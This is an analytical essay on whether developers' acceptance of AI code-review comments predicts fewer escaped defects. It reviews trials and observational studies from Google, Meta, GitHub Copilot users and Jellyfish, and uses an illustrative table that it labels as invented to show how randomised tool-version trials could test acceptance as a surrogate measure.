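At Google, a blind randomised test in September 2025 compared two code-writing models. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that developers accepted 4.5% more of the customised model's code, and that accepted code was 16.8% more likely to survive into the final submission. This survival measure ends at submission, so it does not capture defects discovered after merge.

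Meta ran randomised trials of a tool that drafts code changes in response to human review comments. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when the tool showed more of its drafts, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. Meta then collapsed the drafts for reviewers, and a second trial found no slowdown. An acceptance rate would not have revealed this effect on reviewers, which is a good reason to run randomised trials even when they measure only time.

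*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) is the largest study of an AI reviewer's wider effects. It follows 689 open-source maintainers who began using Copilot code review and 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more review comments on each. With a Copilot review, pull requests from people merged slightly faster, but those from automated accounts merged more slowly.

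Xu and colleagues' study is not a randomised trial, because maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, although the staggered start dates partly make up for this. The study treats merging as a rough sign of quality and does not count bugs or reverts. The same approach could be extended to count both, since open-source projects publish their code history.

Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, counted bugs for 18 of its own developers in the two months before and the two months after it switched on Cursor's Bugbot. Bugs per developer fell from 2.7 to 2.2 while pull requests per developer doubled. The total fell from about 49 bugs to 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jellyfish says this was not a randomised experiment, and some bugs reported in the second period may have come from code merged in the first.

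Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), who work on getting better-qualified reviewers for risky changes at Meta, call for randomised trials with "guardrail" metrics, measures that must not get worse. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on AI-written pull requests, lists linking review evidence to later defects as future work.

### Testing acceptance against escaped defects

A trial of one filter would show whether that filter lets more bugs through, but not whether acceptance is a good guide in general. No published study appears to have tested the general question either.

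A comparison of acceptance rates and escaped defects across teams would be hard to interpret, because teams differ in other ways. A careful team may read comments closely and also write better code, which would make acceptance look like a good predictor of fewer defects even if the comments prevented none. High acceptance could also look harmful, because a team with buggy code may receive more correct warnings and accept more of them.

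Comparing versions of a tool avoids this, provided that chance decides who gets which version. Each trial then yields two numbers, the change in acceptance and the change in escaped defects. Medical researchers test surrogate measures in a similar way, by checking across many trials whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. These results are invented:

| What the maker changed | Acceptance rate | Escaped defects |
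|---|---|---|
| Explained each problem more clearly | Up 6 points | Down 4% |
| Removed false alarms | Up 13 points | No change |
| Removed comments that developers dispute | Up 10 points | Up 5% |
| Used a better model to draft comments | Up 1 point | Down 8% |

A maker with these results would learn that acceptance is a poor guide to which change to keep, because the change that prevents the most defects barely affects it. If the two columns had risen and fallen together across ten or twenty trials, the maker could use acceptance to judge similar changes in future and avoid the long wait.

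One finding from Meta suggests that acceptance might do better than this. *From Code Review to Code Critique* sorts AI review comments by theme. Correctness and reliability made up 25.5% of all comments but 46.1% of those that developers accepted and acted on, while best practices and standards fell from 30.8% to 3.5%. The paper concludes that AI reviewers post too few comments about bugs and security, and that developers are willing to accept them. If so, tuning a reviewer for acceptance at Meta would probably produce more comments about bugs.

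But the accepted comments were a curated subset, and the security figures suggest that it may not represent the rest well. Security made up 2.0% of all comments and 20.1% of accepted ones. Both figures can be true of the same pool only if authors accepted at most about 10% of all comments, far below the rates at most other companies. The four studies that directly compared acceptance by type found no such preference for functional comments.

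If the toolmaker counted incidents at the rates above, each row of the invented table would need about 140,000 changes, too many for most companies to run the full test. The largest toolmakers have enough volume, since GitHub alone has counted 60 million Copilot reviews. But they mostly lack data on outcomes, because incident records belong to their customers. GitHub could still run the test on public projects that agreed to take part, where anyone can see the reverts and bug fixes.
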